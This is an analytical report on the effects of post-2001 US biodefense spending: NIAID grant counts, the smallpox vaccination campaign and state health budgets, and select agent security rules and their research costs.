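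The comparison has another timing problem that NIAID did not raise. The later period begins in October 2000, almost a year before the attacks. The first budget with more than $1 billion for biodefense began in October 2002, so 24 of the period's 52 months had passed before the money that the signatories blamed arrived. The two totals cannot show whether the fall came before or after that date, but yearly counts would.

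NIAID's main objection was that the signatories had counted only grants assessed by four review panels, which are groups of outside scientists who score NIH applications for merit. In 2000, 21 panels reviewed the bacterial physiology grants that NIAID went on to fund, and by 2004 there were 30. As work spreads over more panels, the original four review a smaller share of it, even if the field gets as many grants as before. If all the panels had been the same size, the four panels' share would have fallen from 19% to 13%, a drop of 30%. Panels vary in size, so this is only an illustration, but the effect could be nearly as large as the corrected fall in model-microbe grants.

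NIAID then presented its own count, in which bacterial physiology awards from all panels rose sharply in 2003. This doesn't refute the charge either, because the count includes biodefense awards and could rise even if everything else was shrinking, as the signatories said.

NIAID also objected to using NIH's public grant database, which lists titles and abstracts but not dollar amounts. More abstracts mention "plague" than there are grants to study the plague bacterium. This weakens the top row of the table more than the other two. After 2001 applicants had good reason to mention anthrax in their abstracts, so some of the fifteenfold rise may reflect how scientists described their work, much as Leicht suspects in AI research.

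So the letter is good evidence that what four panels handled declined, but weak evidence that the whole field did, and it doesn't connect either decline to the biodefense budget. Miller printed both sides' data at the time in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* and called the result "certainly not a clear picture". Another protest came from 77 of NIH's own scientists. Miller noted in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that they complained about funding priorities but avoided blaming biodefense.

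### More money, fewer grants

NIAID also published a count of all its research project grants, the standard awards for scientists' work in their own laboratories. Because this count covers the whole institute, it avoids the problem of the four panels. It supports the microbiologists better than NIAID's budget table does.

| Year | Biodefense grants | Other grants | Money for other grants | Average per other grant |
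|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 82 | 3,168 | $1,162 million | $367,000 |
| 2002 | 190 | 3,398 | $1,422 million | $418,000 |
| 2003 | 491 | 3,478 | $1,483 million | $426,000 |
| 2004 | 741 | 3,376 | $1,565 million | $464,000 |
| 2005 (estimate) | 887 | 3,280 | $1,622 million | $495,000 |

Between 2003 and 2005, funding for non-biodefense grants rose by 9%, but their number fell by 198, or 6%, as the average cost of a grant rose by 16%. NIAID attributed the fall to inflation. Grants run for several years and cost more each year, so a budget that has nearly stopped growing can support fewer of them.

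Inflation explains only part of the fall. The Congressional Research Service's conversion of NIH's budget into constant dollars implies that research prices rose by about 7.8% over those two years. If the average grant's cost had risen by only that much, $1,622 million would have paid for about 3,530 grants, slightly more than in 2003. NIAID expected to support 3,280, about 250 fewer, because the average grant also grew in real terms. That growth accounts for about half of the rise in the average grant's cost.

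A comparison with the rest of NIH gives nearly the same number. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democratic Staff, NIH supported 38,219 research project grants in 2003 and 38,908 in 2005. Excluding NIAID's grants, the number rose by 1.4%. If NIAID's other grants had risen at that rate, there would have been about 3,528 in 2005, or 248 more than the institute expected. The 2005 figure is an estimate, and the two sources may define a research project grant slightly differently. Still, both methods suggest that there were about 7% fewer ordinary grants than one would have expected.

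The cause of the larger grants is uncertain. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* found that the average real cost of a grant across NIH rose during the doubling, from about $530,000 to $610,000 in 2021 dollars, and then began to fall. NIAID's ordinary grants, however, kept getting more expensive after 2003. Biodefense could have contributed by bidding up microbiologists' pay, an effect Goolsbee found in defense research. NIAID may also have chosen to support larger projects. A shift toward grants made in response to NIH's calls for research on set topics is an unlikely explanation. The same paper found that these grants rose from 20% to 30% of the total between 1998 and 2005, but in those years they tended to cost less than grants scientists proposed themselves.

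Over the longer period from 2000 to 2005, NIAID's budget for other work rose by 52%, or by 27% after adjusting for a rise of about 19% in research prices. The number of grants rose by only 3.5%. A senior scientist whose grant had grown might have seen these as good years, but a young scientist seeking a first grant would have found hardly more grants than in 2000 and more competitors for them. Carol Gross of the University of California, San Francisco, who signed the letter, made this point about people entering the field. She told UCSF that her own grants had come through so far, but that many excellent scientists had gone without.

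### The price of changing subject

The signatories also wrote that scientists and institutions were leaving ordinary microbiology. NIAID's reply on this was milder than its reply on money. It did not deny that researchers were moving, but argued that they would still add to knowledge of infectious disease and that fields had always changed in this way. When the SARS virus appeared, for example, established influenza researchers took it up without harm to influenza research.

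The limited evidence on which researchers moved into biodefense consists mostly of anecdotes and loose estimates. Tucker wrote that NIH's money for dangerous pathogens had attracted "thousands of academic scientists". That figure is hard to reconcile with NIAID's 887 biodefense grants, unless he was counting everyone in the laboratories that held them. Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* opened with Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin who studied how bacteria sense oxygen. Money in her field was growing scarce, and she was wondering whether to move into biodefense.

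Research on other NIH programs gives a better idea of how strongly the biodefense money is likely to have attracted scientists from other subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied NIH's targeted calls, each of which sets aside about $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic such as brain tumors in children. He measured how close each call's topic was to scientists' earlier publications, and used their choices about whether to apply to estimate how much money it takes to make up for the trouble of changing subject. He concluded that even a small change of direction requires a substantial amount of funding.

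In an earlier version of the study, getting a scientist to move one standard deviation, on a scale of how similar the new project is to the old work, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Such a move is smaller than it sounds. An example in the appendix to Myers is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about an average one. Getting this scientist to choose the second project over the first would take a fourfold increase in grant money.

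Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a larger shift, a 30% change in the content of a scientist's work, would cost roughly $4 million, well above what any common NIH grant pays. A topic's closeness to a scientist's earlier work also affected who applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

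NIAID's biodefense grants were too small to persuade many scientists to make such moves. They averaged about $546,000 a year in 2005, and NIH research grants normally last three to five years, so a typical one was worth between $1.6 million and $2.7 million. In 2004 NIAID funded 25.9% of biodefense applications, only slightly more than the 23.5% of other applications it funded. By Myers's estimates, a specialist in harmless soil bacteria had little reason to switch to anthrax, but someone already working on a close relative of a listed pathogen had a strong reason to apply. The program therefore probably recruited mainly from neighboring subjects and encouraged many researchers to redescribe their existing work as biodefense. If grants for model microbes did fall, it was more likely because laboratories failed to renew their funding than because they converted to biodefense.

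Myers studied small, one-off funding calls, however, whereas the biodefense program was large and lasting and also paid for new laboratories and training. Students who have not yet specialized are presumably much cheaper to attract than professors, so such a program could change a field by recruiting them, even if no established scientist switched fields.

He also isolated the effect of winning a grant by comparing applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more and moved closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. This suggests that ordinary lines of research can recover once targeted money stops, though biodefense funding was still level in 2006 and so offered no early test. He also found that targeted calls attracted scientists who were more productive,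 which may more than offset the calls' extra cost. This helps NIH, but a civilian field that loses its most productive members to such a call is hurt more than a head count would suggest.

### What counted as biodefense

All these figures depend on what NIAID counted as biodefense, and it reclassified work both into and out of that category.

Before 2003, NIAID paid for many studies of anthrax, plague and similar agents from its general microbiology budget. It then moved them to a separate biodefense budget, which freed general money for grants on other microbes. This relabeling makes biodefense research look newer than it was. It may also explain part of the fall in other grants after 2003, because an anthrax grant reclassified on renewal would count as a loss to general microbiology even though the same laboratory continued the same work. NIAID did not publish how many grants it moved,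 so the shortfall of about 250 is best taken as an upper estimate of the real loss.

The biodefense budget also paid for work that most people would call public health. The priority list ran to more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, the SARS virus and common causes of food poisoning. Between 2000 and 2004 NIAID's spending on outside research into *Salmonella* rose by 270%, into *Shigella* by 560% and into tuberculosis by 105%. NIAID credited biodefense money with much of the increase for the food-borne microbes. It gave percentages without dollar amounts, and a small program can easily grow by 560%, so the figures establish the direction of change better than its size. But the signatories had themselves listed tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis as neglected diseases of high public health importance, and biodefense was paying for research on all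 three. (Whether such research later helped in a pandemic is a separate question, as is the strain that preparing for an attack put on local health departments.)

NIAID had no similar answer to the complaint about model microbes. Its lists of growing subjects contain only organisms that cause disease. It argued that scientists working on a biodefense pathogen study many processes common to all bacteria, such as how cells move molecules across their membranes. That is true, but biologists chose the model species because they are safe and easy to work with, and security rules soon made the listed pathogens harder to handle. The signatories' complaint about basic microbiology is therefore stronger than their complaint about disease research, although the decline they reported came from only four panels.

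They recommended, among other things, that NIH widen its definition of biodefense to include basic research on microbes. In effect, they asked NIH to label basic research as biodefense so that it could receive some of the biodefense money. Two years later, Ebright said that NIH had met with more than 50 microbiologists but had made no substantive change.

Their charge that NIH had diverted research funds does not hold, at least for NIAID's own budget. But NIH did change which questions its grants addressed. In 2005, 887 of NIAID's 4,167 research project grants were for biodefense, compared with 82 of 3,250 in 2000, so biodefense accounted for 805 of the 917 additional grants. Most of this was still open civilian science. University scientists competed for the grants, and when they proposed their own projects, the same panels judged biodefense and other applications together. Judith Reppy,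 a Cornell scholar of science and technology, concluded that no "biomedical-military-industrial complex" had emerged after 2001, according to Scientific American's *Science after 9/11*, published ten years after the attacks. The program increased the total amount of open research on infectious disease, which counts as crowding in. Research on questions that scientists pick for themselves kept its budget but had up to 250 fewer grants by 2005 than it should have had.

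## Health departments and the smallpox vaccination campaign, 2002–2004

At NIH, biodefense money mostly supplemented the allergy and infectious disease institute's other research funding. State and local health departments had more trouble separating biodefense from routine work, because the nurses and epidemiologists who would respond to an attack also ran tuberculosis clinics and vaccinated children. In 2002 these departments received an unusually large sum of federal money, but many cut routine services anyway. The security program caused some of those cuts, though others would have happened without it because most states were running out of money at the same time.

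### The preparedness grants

On January 10, 2002, President George W. Bush signed a bill that sent $1.1 billion to states, territories and a few large cities to prepare for biological attacks. *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner, 2004), a history based largely on interviews with state officials, describes how badly health departments needed the money. About 78% of the country's 3,000 county and city departments had directors with no graduate training. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, tested e-mail to local departments, only 35% of the messages arrived.

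For *Progress and Peril*, Gursky (2003) interviewed 42 state and local health officials in ten states about how they used the grants. The CDC distributed $918 million, and another agency gave $120 million to hospitals. Each state received at least $5 million plus an amount based on its population, but it got only a fifth of the money before federal officials approved its plan. Nearly all the officials interviewed wanted to spend the grants in ways that would also help with ordinary outbreaks. Eleven complained that the federal rules were too rigid for this.

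Health departments found it easier to get money than staff. The median local department had 13 full-time staff. States had hiring freezes, trained epidemiologists were scarce, and few specialists wanted a badly paid job that might disappear with the next federal budget. Kentucky's health commissioner told Markowitz and Rosner that his department might not have been able to make good use of more than the $15 million it received. Much of the new work therefore fell to existing staff. Kentucky moved maternal and child health doctors to bioterrorism, so the department's headcount stayed the same but their old program had fewer people.

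A grant could even cost a department money. The journalist Judith Scherr reported that Onondaga County, New York, received $458,000 for preparedness and spent $485,635 more than that. Its health commissioner said that tuberculosis control, cancer programs and home visits to women with high-risk pregnancies were left short of resources. Although all the federal money was new, the county's displacement rate was about 0.5 if the whole overrun came out of such programs.

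### Half a million vaccinations

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but American officials suspected that Iraq and other states had kept the virus. On December 13, 2002, President Bush announced a campaign to vaccinate people before any attack. According to the National Academies' *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*, the CDC's vaccine advisers had recommended in June that only designated response teams be vaccinated, a group their chairman put at up to 20,000 people. The administration planned to vaccinate 500,000 health workers, then up to 10 million other health and emergency workers, and finally any member of the public who insisted. The advisers raised their figure to 500,000 in October. Their chairman called this a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate based on about 100 people at each of the country's 5,100 acute-care hospitals, but some observers suspected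 political pressure.

By June 2003, 37,608 people had received the vaccine, or 7.5% of the first target, and the total was still below 40,000 at the end of 2004. Texas had hoped to vaccinate 40,000 people in the first phase but had vaccinated 2,700 by mid-April 2003.

Health workers had several reasons to decline. The vaccine contains a live virus, vaccinia, which cannot cause smallpox but can spread from the vaccination site to people with eczema or weak immune systems. Some recipients died of heart attacks, and others developed inflammation of the heart. The CDC's advisers came to regard the inflammation as an effect of the vaccine, and in June 2003 they recommended stopping after the first group. Workers also didn't know who would pay if the vaccine made them ill, and a compensation bill passed in mid-April, months after vaccinations began. More than half of Virginia's 88 hospitals with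 emergency services refused to take part until someone settled liability and compensation.

### An unexplained threat

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the campaign in 2005. Its report, *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, puts much of the blame on the government's failure to explain its reasons. In 2002 surveys, most health workers supported vaccinating a limited number of responders and said they would volunteer if chosen. Then the government asked them to accept a known risk from the vaccine without telling them much about the threat. Bush said there was no information that an attack was imminent, yet the CDC wanted states to carry out the first vaccinations within 30 days.

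Without a clear rationale for the campaign, people guessed at one. The president of one large hospital system told the review committee that he lacked the evidence to justify vaccinating even 100 employees, and had wondered whether officials were hiding something worse. Many others connected the campaign with the coming war in Iraq. State health officials were still asking for the rationale several months after vaccinations began, and the committee knew of no answer. When American inspectors in Iraq found no evidence of smallpox, the government neither updated nor repeated its assessment of the threat.

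The committee accepted that some of the intelligence was secret and that the CDC may not have seen all of it. But officials had failed to explain why they chose these groups and numbers, which are public health questions that would seem to need little secrecy. The committee inferred that the top of the executive branch had probably constrained the CDC. It concluded that the campaign had damaged health departments' trust in the agency, and recommended weighing security against scientific evidence in a way that would preserve the CDC's independent voice.

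Nobody can say how many more people would have volunteered with a better explanation, since the heart problems and the delay over compensation would have discouraged many anyway. Still, the case shows that a lack of openness can damage the security program itself, because the government needed civilian professionals to act on its judgment and they were used to seeing the evidence first.

### Staff time

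The vaccinations themselves cost little compared with the grants. According to Scherr, the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), which represents local departments, estimated that each cost between $154 and $284, including training and follow-up. At that rate, vaccinating 37,608 people would have cost between $6 million and $11 million, at most about 1% of the first year's grants.

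Most of the burden came from preparing for half a million volunteers, which took staff time whether or not they came. "It took everything we had for months—and no one was vaccinated," one official told Gursky. Others had put off outbreak investigations, pandemic influenza planning and hurricane precautions. The Institute of Medicine's committee collected reports of delayed childhood immunizations, canceled family planning clinics and cuts in tobacco control. California took staff mainly from its immunization program, because they had the most relevant skills or were at least closest at hand.

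The campaign displaced other security work too. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003) reports that 79% of 539 local agencies in a March 2003 NACCHO survey said smallpox work had hurt their other bioterrorism preparations. Infection Control Today's *NACCHO Official Says Unfunded Smallpox Vaccination Program Hurts Readiness* gives the figure as more than 58% of 718 respondents. Both figures may well describe the same answers, since 79% of 539 is about 59% of 718.

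NACCHO also asked about preparedness as a whole. Scherr reported that 53% of responding agencies said preparedness made routine services difficult to maintain, while 37% said the new money had also helped other programs. She gave no sample size, date or wording for the survey, so these percentages are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. Agencies that found services difficult to maintain may also have kept providing them. Both findings can be true, because a department could lose a nurse to smallpox planning and gain a better laboratory in the same year.

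People disagreed even within Berkeley. The city's health director told Scherr that her department hadn't "cut back on anything" and was using the first significant money it had ever received for rebuilding public health. A volunteer health commissioner worried that staff were spending less time in poor minority neighborhoods.

### Was the money wasted?

In *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004) made the harshest charge, that preparedness programs had contributed to death and illness and had wasted public health resources "without evidence of benefit". This is largely fair for the vaccination campaign, which harmed some people's health, and nobody has produced clear evidence that the threat existed. Even so, many officials who disliked the campaign told Gursky that they had learned from it how to work with hospitals and plan mass immunizations.

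Applied to the grants, the charge goes too far. Markowitz and Rosner list many concrete gains:

- Texas went from eight laboratories open during working hours to ten that could test around the clock.
- Virginia filled 20 of 35 new posts for district epidemiologists.
- Colorado hired 14 epidemiologists to track disease.

The officials in Gursky's study rated their readiness for a major biological attack at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.6 for 2001. These ratings are weak evidence because the officials were grading their own work and scoring 2001 from memory. GAO's *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Programs* found in 2004 that every state had made progress but none had met all the requirements of its 2002 grant. A year earlier, GAO had reported in *Preparedness Varied across State and Local Jurisdictions* that officials were improving coordination and communications more readily than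 they could fix staff shortages and weak laboratories.

Sidel and Levy (2004) made a more careful version of the argument in *Terrorism "Preparedness"*. They conceded that some of the spending had helped departments deal with natural infections, but complained that it did little to restore essential services and often drew workers away from them. They thought this diversion had contributed to Seattle's worst tuberculosis outbreak in 30 years, but they also blamed the city's shrinking health budget and gave no way to separate the effects of the two.

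### The states' own cuts

The same problem affects most of the evidence. By Gursky's figures, states faced combined budget gaps of $37.8 billion in 2002 and $75 billion in 2003, many times the size of the grants. Ohio cut its health department's budget by more than a fifth. Massachusetts nearly eliminated a tobacco control program that other states had treated as a model. The state also removed 50,000 people from Medicaid, the public insurance program for the poor. Medicaid was unrelated to bioterrorism, so the shortage of revenue is the more likely cause of these cuts.

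North Dakota offers a rough comparison because it had the same federal grants and smallpox campaign as other states but was one of only two to report that their budgets were in good shape. Its budget director told Markowitz and Rosner that the new emphasis on bioterrorism had not drained resources. One official's account from a small state is weak evidence, but it fits the view that the fiscal crisis caused most of the lasting damage. The campaign took nurses and planners off other work for some months in 2003, a sharper but probably shorter effect than that of the budget cuts, which closed programs.

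The causes are harder to separate in New Jersey. Before the September 11 attacks, state officials had hoped for money to treat 40,000 more people for drug and alcohol problems. The deputy health commissioner said that nobody was listening after the attacks, and he blamed the budget crisis, bioterrorism and smallpox together.

### Did states replace their own spending?

The 2002 law forbade states to use the grants to replace their own spending. When Gursky asked officials directly whether this had happened, 29 immediately said no, and several added that it would be illegal. After further questions, 12 officials from seven of the ten states either admitted to it or described something that looked like it. In the clearest case, a state replaced all its funding for the services it required of a local department with bioterrorism money, dollar for dollar, and expected the department to provide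 those services and do the bioterrorism work too.

Wisconsin had a deficit of more than $1 billion. John Chapin, a senior health official there who later resigned over the smallpox campaign, told Markowitz and Rosner that legislators thought they could spend less on public health because "the feds were doing it". The ban on replacing state money with federal money was hard to enforce, because states keep their accounts differently and nobody agreed on what counted as replacement. A state in deficit could say that it would have made the cut anyway, and often that was probably true.

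Some departments used the grants to save jobs. Ohio used bioterrorism money to rehire people it had laid off, and one official told Gursky that he had held new posts open until staff at risk of dismissal could apply. The grants kept these workers in public health but moved them to different work. A tobacco control specialist who moved to bioterrorism stopped doing tobacco control and needed retraining to be much use in the new job.

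### After the emergency

The grants for 2003 matched those for 2002, and the program outlasted the smallpox campaign by many years. *Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments* (Donovan, Markiewicz and Horney, 2014) puts the CDC's total funding since 2002 at more than $9 billion. That averages roughly $750 million a year over about twelve years, compared with $918 million in the first year, and inflation further reduced the value of later grants.

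Donovan and colleagues studied North Carolina, which had set up seven regional teams in December 2001 to help local health departments prepare for emergencies. In 2011 the state merged the teams into four offices and cut their budget and staff by about a third. The researchers surveyed every local department in the state and compared the answers with those from a 2009 survey. Of 69 kinds of help, about two-thirds reached significantly fewer departments in 2012 than in 2009. The share of departments getting help with planning for pandemic influenza fell from 59% to 13%.

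The comparison exaggerates the decline. The earlier survey covered a full year and took place during the swine flu pandemic, while the later one covered only six months. By then, other state offices had also taken over some of the work, including disease surveillance. But departments also rated the help they received lower, at 2.9 out of 4, down from 3.3.

In *Giants on Clay Feet* (2022), the historian Claas Kirchhelle argues that short bursts of emergency funding never repaired the local public health laboratories that the United States and Britain had been cutting since the 1970s. Better central systems for reporting disease even helped officials justify further cuts, because national agencies seemed able to manage with fewer local tests.

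## Security rules for pathogen research after 2001

While Congress was raising the biodefense budget, it also restricted who could handle the organisms that the money was for. Such restrictions can hinder research in ways that budget tables don't show. A laboratory can double its income and still lose months to background checks, destroy samples it would rather keep, or stop inviting colleagues from abroad. Scientists could still publish their results, which they can't do when a government withholds the results of an AI test, but the rules made it harder for them to obtain microbes, use laboratories and work with each other.

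### The select agent system

The first rules came before the 2001 anthrax attacks. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a large culture collection. No law prohibited him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes the 1996 law that followed, which required the government to list dangerous "select agents" and regulate their shipment. Laboratories that only kept these agents didn't have to register, so the CDC's list was probably incomplete when the FBI asked in 2001 which laboratories held the strain of anthrax found in the letters. Stephen Morse worked for the CDC, which runs much of the system, and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules,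 so he is well informed but not neutral.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. It also barred "restricted persons" from possessing, shipping or receiving select agents. The ban covers fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, people with a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces, and anyone under indictment for or convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also covers people with certain official findings of mental illness and citizens, other than permanent US residents, of countries that the State Department considers supporters of terrorism.

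The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 added most of the daily compliance work. Any institution that holds a select agent must register, accept inspections and limit access to people with a legitimate need. Each person with access fills out a form and supplies two fingerprint cards for an FBI check, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The FBI checks whether the person falls into an excluded category or has suspected links to terrorism or foreign powers. Federal officials must also approve and track shipments between laboratories.

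The list grew from about 40 agents and toxins to 79 by 2008, according to *Trimming tiers*. It ranged from smallpox and Ebola to crop diseases, and for years much the same controls applied to all of them. After a 2010 executive order, officials shortened the list and put 13 agents in a "Tier 1" with extra requirements, including three physical barriers, intrusion alarms and continuing assessment of staff. Since then they have changed Tier 1 only twice, both times to add an organism, and they have published no criteria for removing an agent from the list. This is hard to reconcile with Floyd's condition that exceptional measures end once the threat is gone.

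Some experiments also need approval in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted experiments* reports four violations of this rule, two of which led to civil penalties between $40,000 and $1 million. Richard Ebright, who organized the microbiologists' protest against biodefense spending, called the review requirement "the one small bright spot" in American oversight of pathogen research. He wanted more security regulation but less security spending, which shows that the two don't have to go together.

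### The Carnegie Mellon study

In May 2010, M. Beatrice Dias, Leonardo Reyes-Gonzalez, Francisco Veloso and Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University published the main attempt to measure how the two laws affected research. Their study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), compared work on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002. They excluded papers that the rules would not affect, such as reviews. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They took funding figures from NIH's grant database and one kept by the RAND Corporation, and asked researchers in interviews whether the patterns matched their experience.

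The number of papers published each year on the regulated organisms rose substantially, but funding rose faster, so the cost per paper increased. That cost can be calculated from the averages Morse gives.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
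| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

The study's best-known result, a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent research, matches the first two rows before adjusting for the third. But papers on *Klebsiella*, which the select agent rules don't cover, also became about 1.5 times as expensive. After dividing by that figure, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

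Several losses that scientists had feared did not occur. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus from the field and no sign of "gatekeeper" institutions controlling it. More organizations took part than before, and the US Army collaborated more. Even after controlling for funding, the researchers found an influx of new authors into work with the live pathogens, but not into work with *Klebsiella*. But many of the newcomers soon left, and turnover rose. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. If he is right, the turnover may have resulted more from the supply of student places than from frustration over paperwork.

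Papers with both American and foreign authors increased for Ebola but declined for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which is surprising because the rules mainly govern possession of the dangerous organism itself. Scientists may have been avoiding anything connected with anthrax, or something other than the rules may have caused the decline.

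### Why papers per dollar can mislead

A surge in funding can by itself lower the number of papers published per million dollars. Suppose a field has $2 million a year and publishes 34 papers, or 17 per million. Its budget then jumps to $20 million. The original laboratories carry on as before, and the new $18 million produces another 26 papers. The field now publishes 60 papers, or three per million, although no rule has slowed anyone down. The new money produces fewer papers per dollar because new groups have to train staff and buy equipment, and because the most promising projects probably had funding already.

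Timing makes this worse. The large sums began arriving in late 2002, but research grants usually last several years, and papers often appear after the money has been spent. A comparison that begins in 2002 therefore counts a lot of early spending but few results, though the distortion should shrink once a budget levels off.

Some of the money was unlikely to produce many papers. GAO traced the expansion of high-containment laboratories to the demand for drugs and vaccines after the anthrax attacks. If the funding totals included construction, they would make research look less productive than it was. Morse adds that the study did not consider the kind of research involved or the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment animal studies. Testing a vaccine in monkeys costs more than growing bacteria in a dish, and may yield only one paper. He also says universities were charging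 more of their scientists' salaries to grants, but that should have affected *Klebsiella* research too, so the comparison probably accounts for it.

The comparison with *Klebsiella* doesn't rule out the funding surge as the cause, because *Klebsiella* had neither the new rules nor the new money. A better comparison would use a microbe that got the money without the rules. *Salmonella* and *Shigella* would be good candidates, since NIAID's spending on both rose steeply after 2001 and neither is on the select agent list. The SARS virus is another, because it was a biodefense priority for years before officials added it to the list in 2013. If papers per dollar fell as much for these microbes as for anthrax, the surge would be the more likely cause.

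Interviews give more direct evidence that the rules slowed research. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports that some researchers told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, which included recording exact volumes whenever they moved drops of virus between containers. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory, but by 2010 a newcomer waited six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research money for required security upgrades. The rules clearly raised costs, but the adjusted figures of 3.7 and 1.5 probably overstate the increase.

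### Destroyed samples and foreign partners

A laboratory that rarely used its select agents could comply most cheaply by getting rid of them. *Sweeping controls on select agents* (Brickley, 2002) reported that the government expected its new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Ten years later, a little over 400 facilities had registered. Some of the difference may be due to laboratories giving up their samples, but the forecast may also have been too high.

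Microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed colleagues across the country and documented 13 episodes in which scientists had destroyed viral, bacterial or fungal strains, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). Old strains can unexpectedly become useful. Collections of influenza viruses, for example, helped researchers understand the 2009 pandemic strain. Imperiale said the survey could not show how common the practice was and might have missed cases. Morse said that the CDC worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that some might have disappeared anyway for lack of steady funding. The survey does not establish how many of the losses the rules caused.

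The new rules directly reduced civilian research on valley fever, a lung disease that struck 50,000 people a year and is caught from a soil fungus. John Galgiani of the University of Arizona wanted to know why it was spreading in southern Arizona, and he depended on other laboratories to send him strains from patients. *Select agent security clearance stymies research*, in The Scientist, reported that under the rules those laboratories destroyed the samples instead. The select agent list that Morse printed in 2015 no longer includes the fungus.

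The nationality ban excluded some foreign scientists. Keith, writing from the universities' side, objected that some of the new laws replaced educational institutions' judgment with that of law enforcement. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, found that many institutions had also cut visiting-scientist programs and limited their select agent staff to save money on personnel security. However, they spoke to a limited number of people and warned that almost no quantitative data existed on such indirect effects.

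Just over 20% of the researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate at home and abroad. Hensley told Grant that she had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from a German institute, where doctors had sent an American soldier infected in Afghanistan. She only partly blamed American restrictions, because other countries had adopted similar laws and the Army had added its own requirements.

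### The anthrax letters and the case for control

The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 30 years as a researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. If so, the attack came from inside American biodefense. Berger and colleagues attribute the later tightening of the rules partly to the FBI's conclusion and partly to an accident at Texas A&M University, where a researcher not approved to work with select agents caught brucellosis in an approved laboratory.

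No court tested the FBI's conclusion, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him. The scientific case relied on genetic similarities between the mailed spores and those in a flask in his care. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and concluded in 2011 that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not prove it alone. Later writers have also been cautious. Morse says that the spores "presumably" came from a federal laboratory, and *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents*, a 2026 review, calls the attack a suspected insider crime.

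Even if the FBI was right about Ivins, the 2002 rules were a poor match for the threat. A veteran Army scientist with no criminal record would probably have passed the background check. The Tier 1 requirement to keep assessing staff addresses insiders more directly. Meanwhile, biodefense funding was increasing the number of insiders. By the end of 2012, 13,171 people had approval to work with select agents, and GAO found that high-containment laboratories had initially expanded without a coordinated strategy across the government. If Ivins was innocent, the insider rules lose their main example, though there were other reasons to worry about his laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* reports that the laboratory halted this research in February 2009 after finding problems with how it tracked dangerous microbes.

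The case for the rules on shipment and registration is stronger. They would have made Harris's purchase much harder, and they created the list of laboratories that investigators lacked in 2001. Between 2004 and 2010 institutions reported no thefts. Out of 3,412 transfers, investigators confirmed one loss, a sample of Valley fever fungus that the FBI believed a shipping facility had destroyed. Without similar records from before the rules, these figures can't show how many thefts the system prevented. The system also offers little protection against someone who collects microbes outdoors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that all select agents except smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus occur in nature, in hospital laboratories, or in sick people and animals. In a survey of researchers that Morse cites, 93.4% said that select agents should be regulated, and respondents rated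 the background check the most effective part of the system.

Other governments responded differently to the same attack. Germany passed no new biosecurity law. It treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease and relied on safety laws, the oldest of which, from 1900, required scientists to hold a license to work with dangerous pathogens. Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001, but its approach never faced a real attack. France chose strict controls backed by judicial sanctions, according to *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*.

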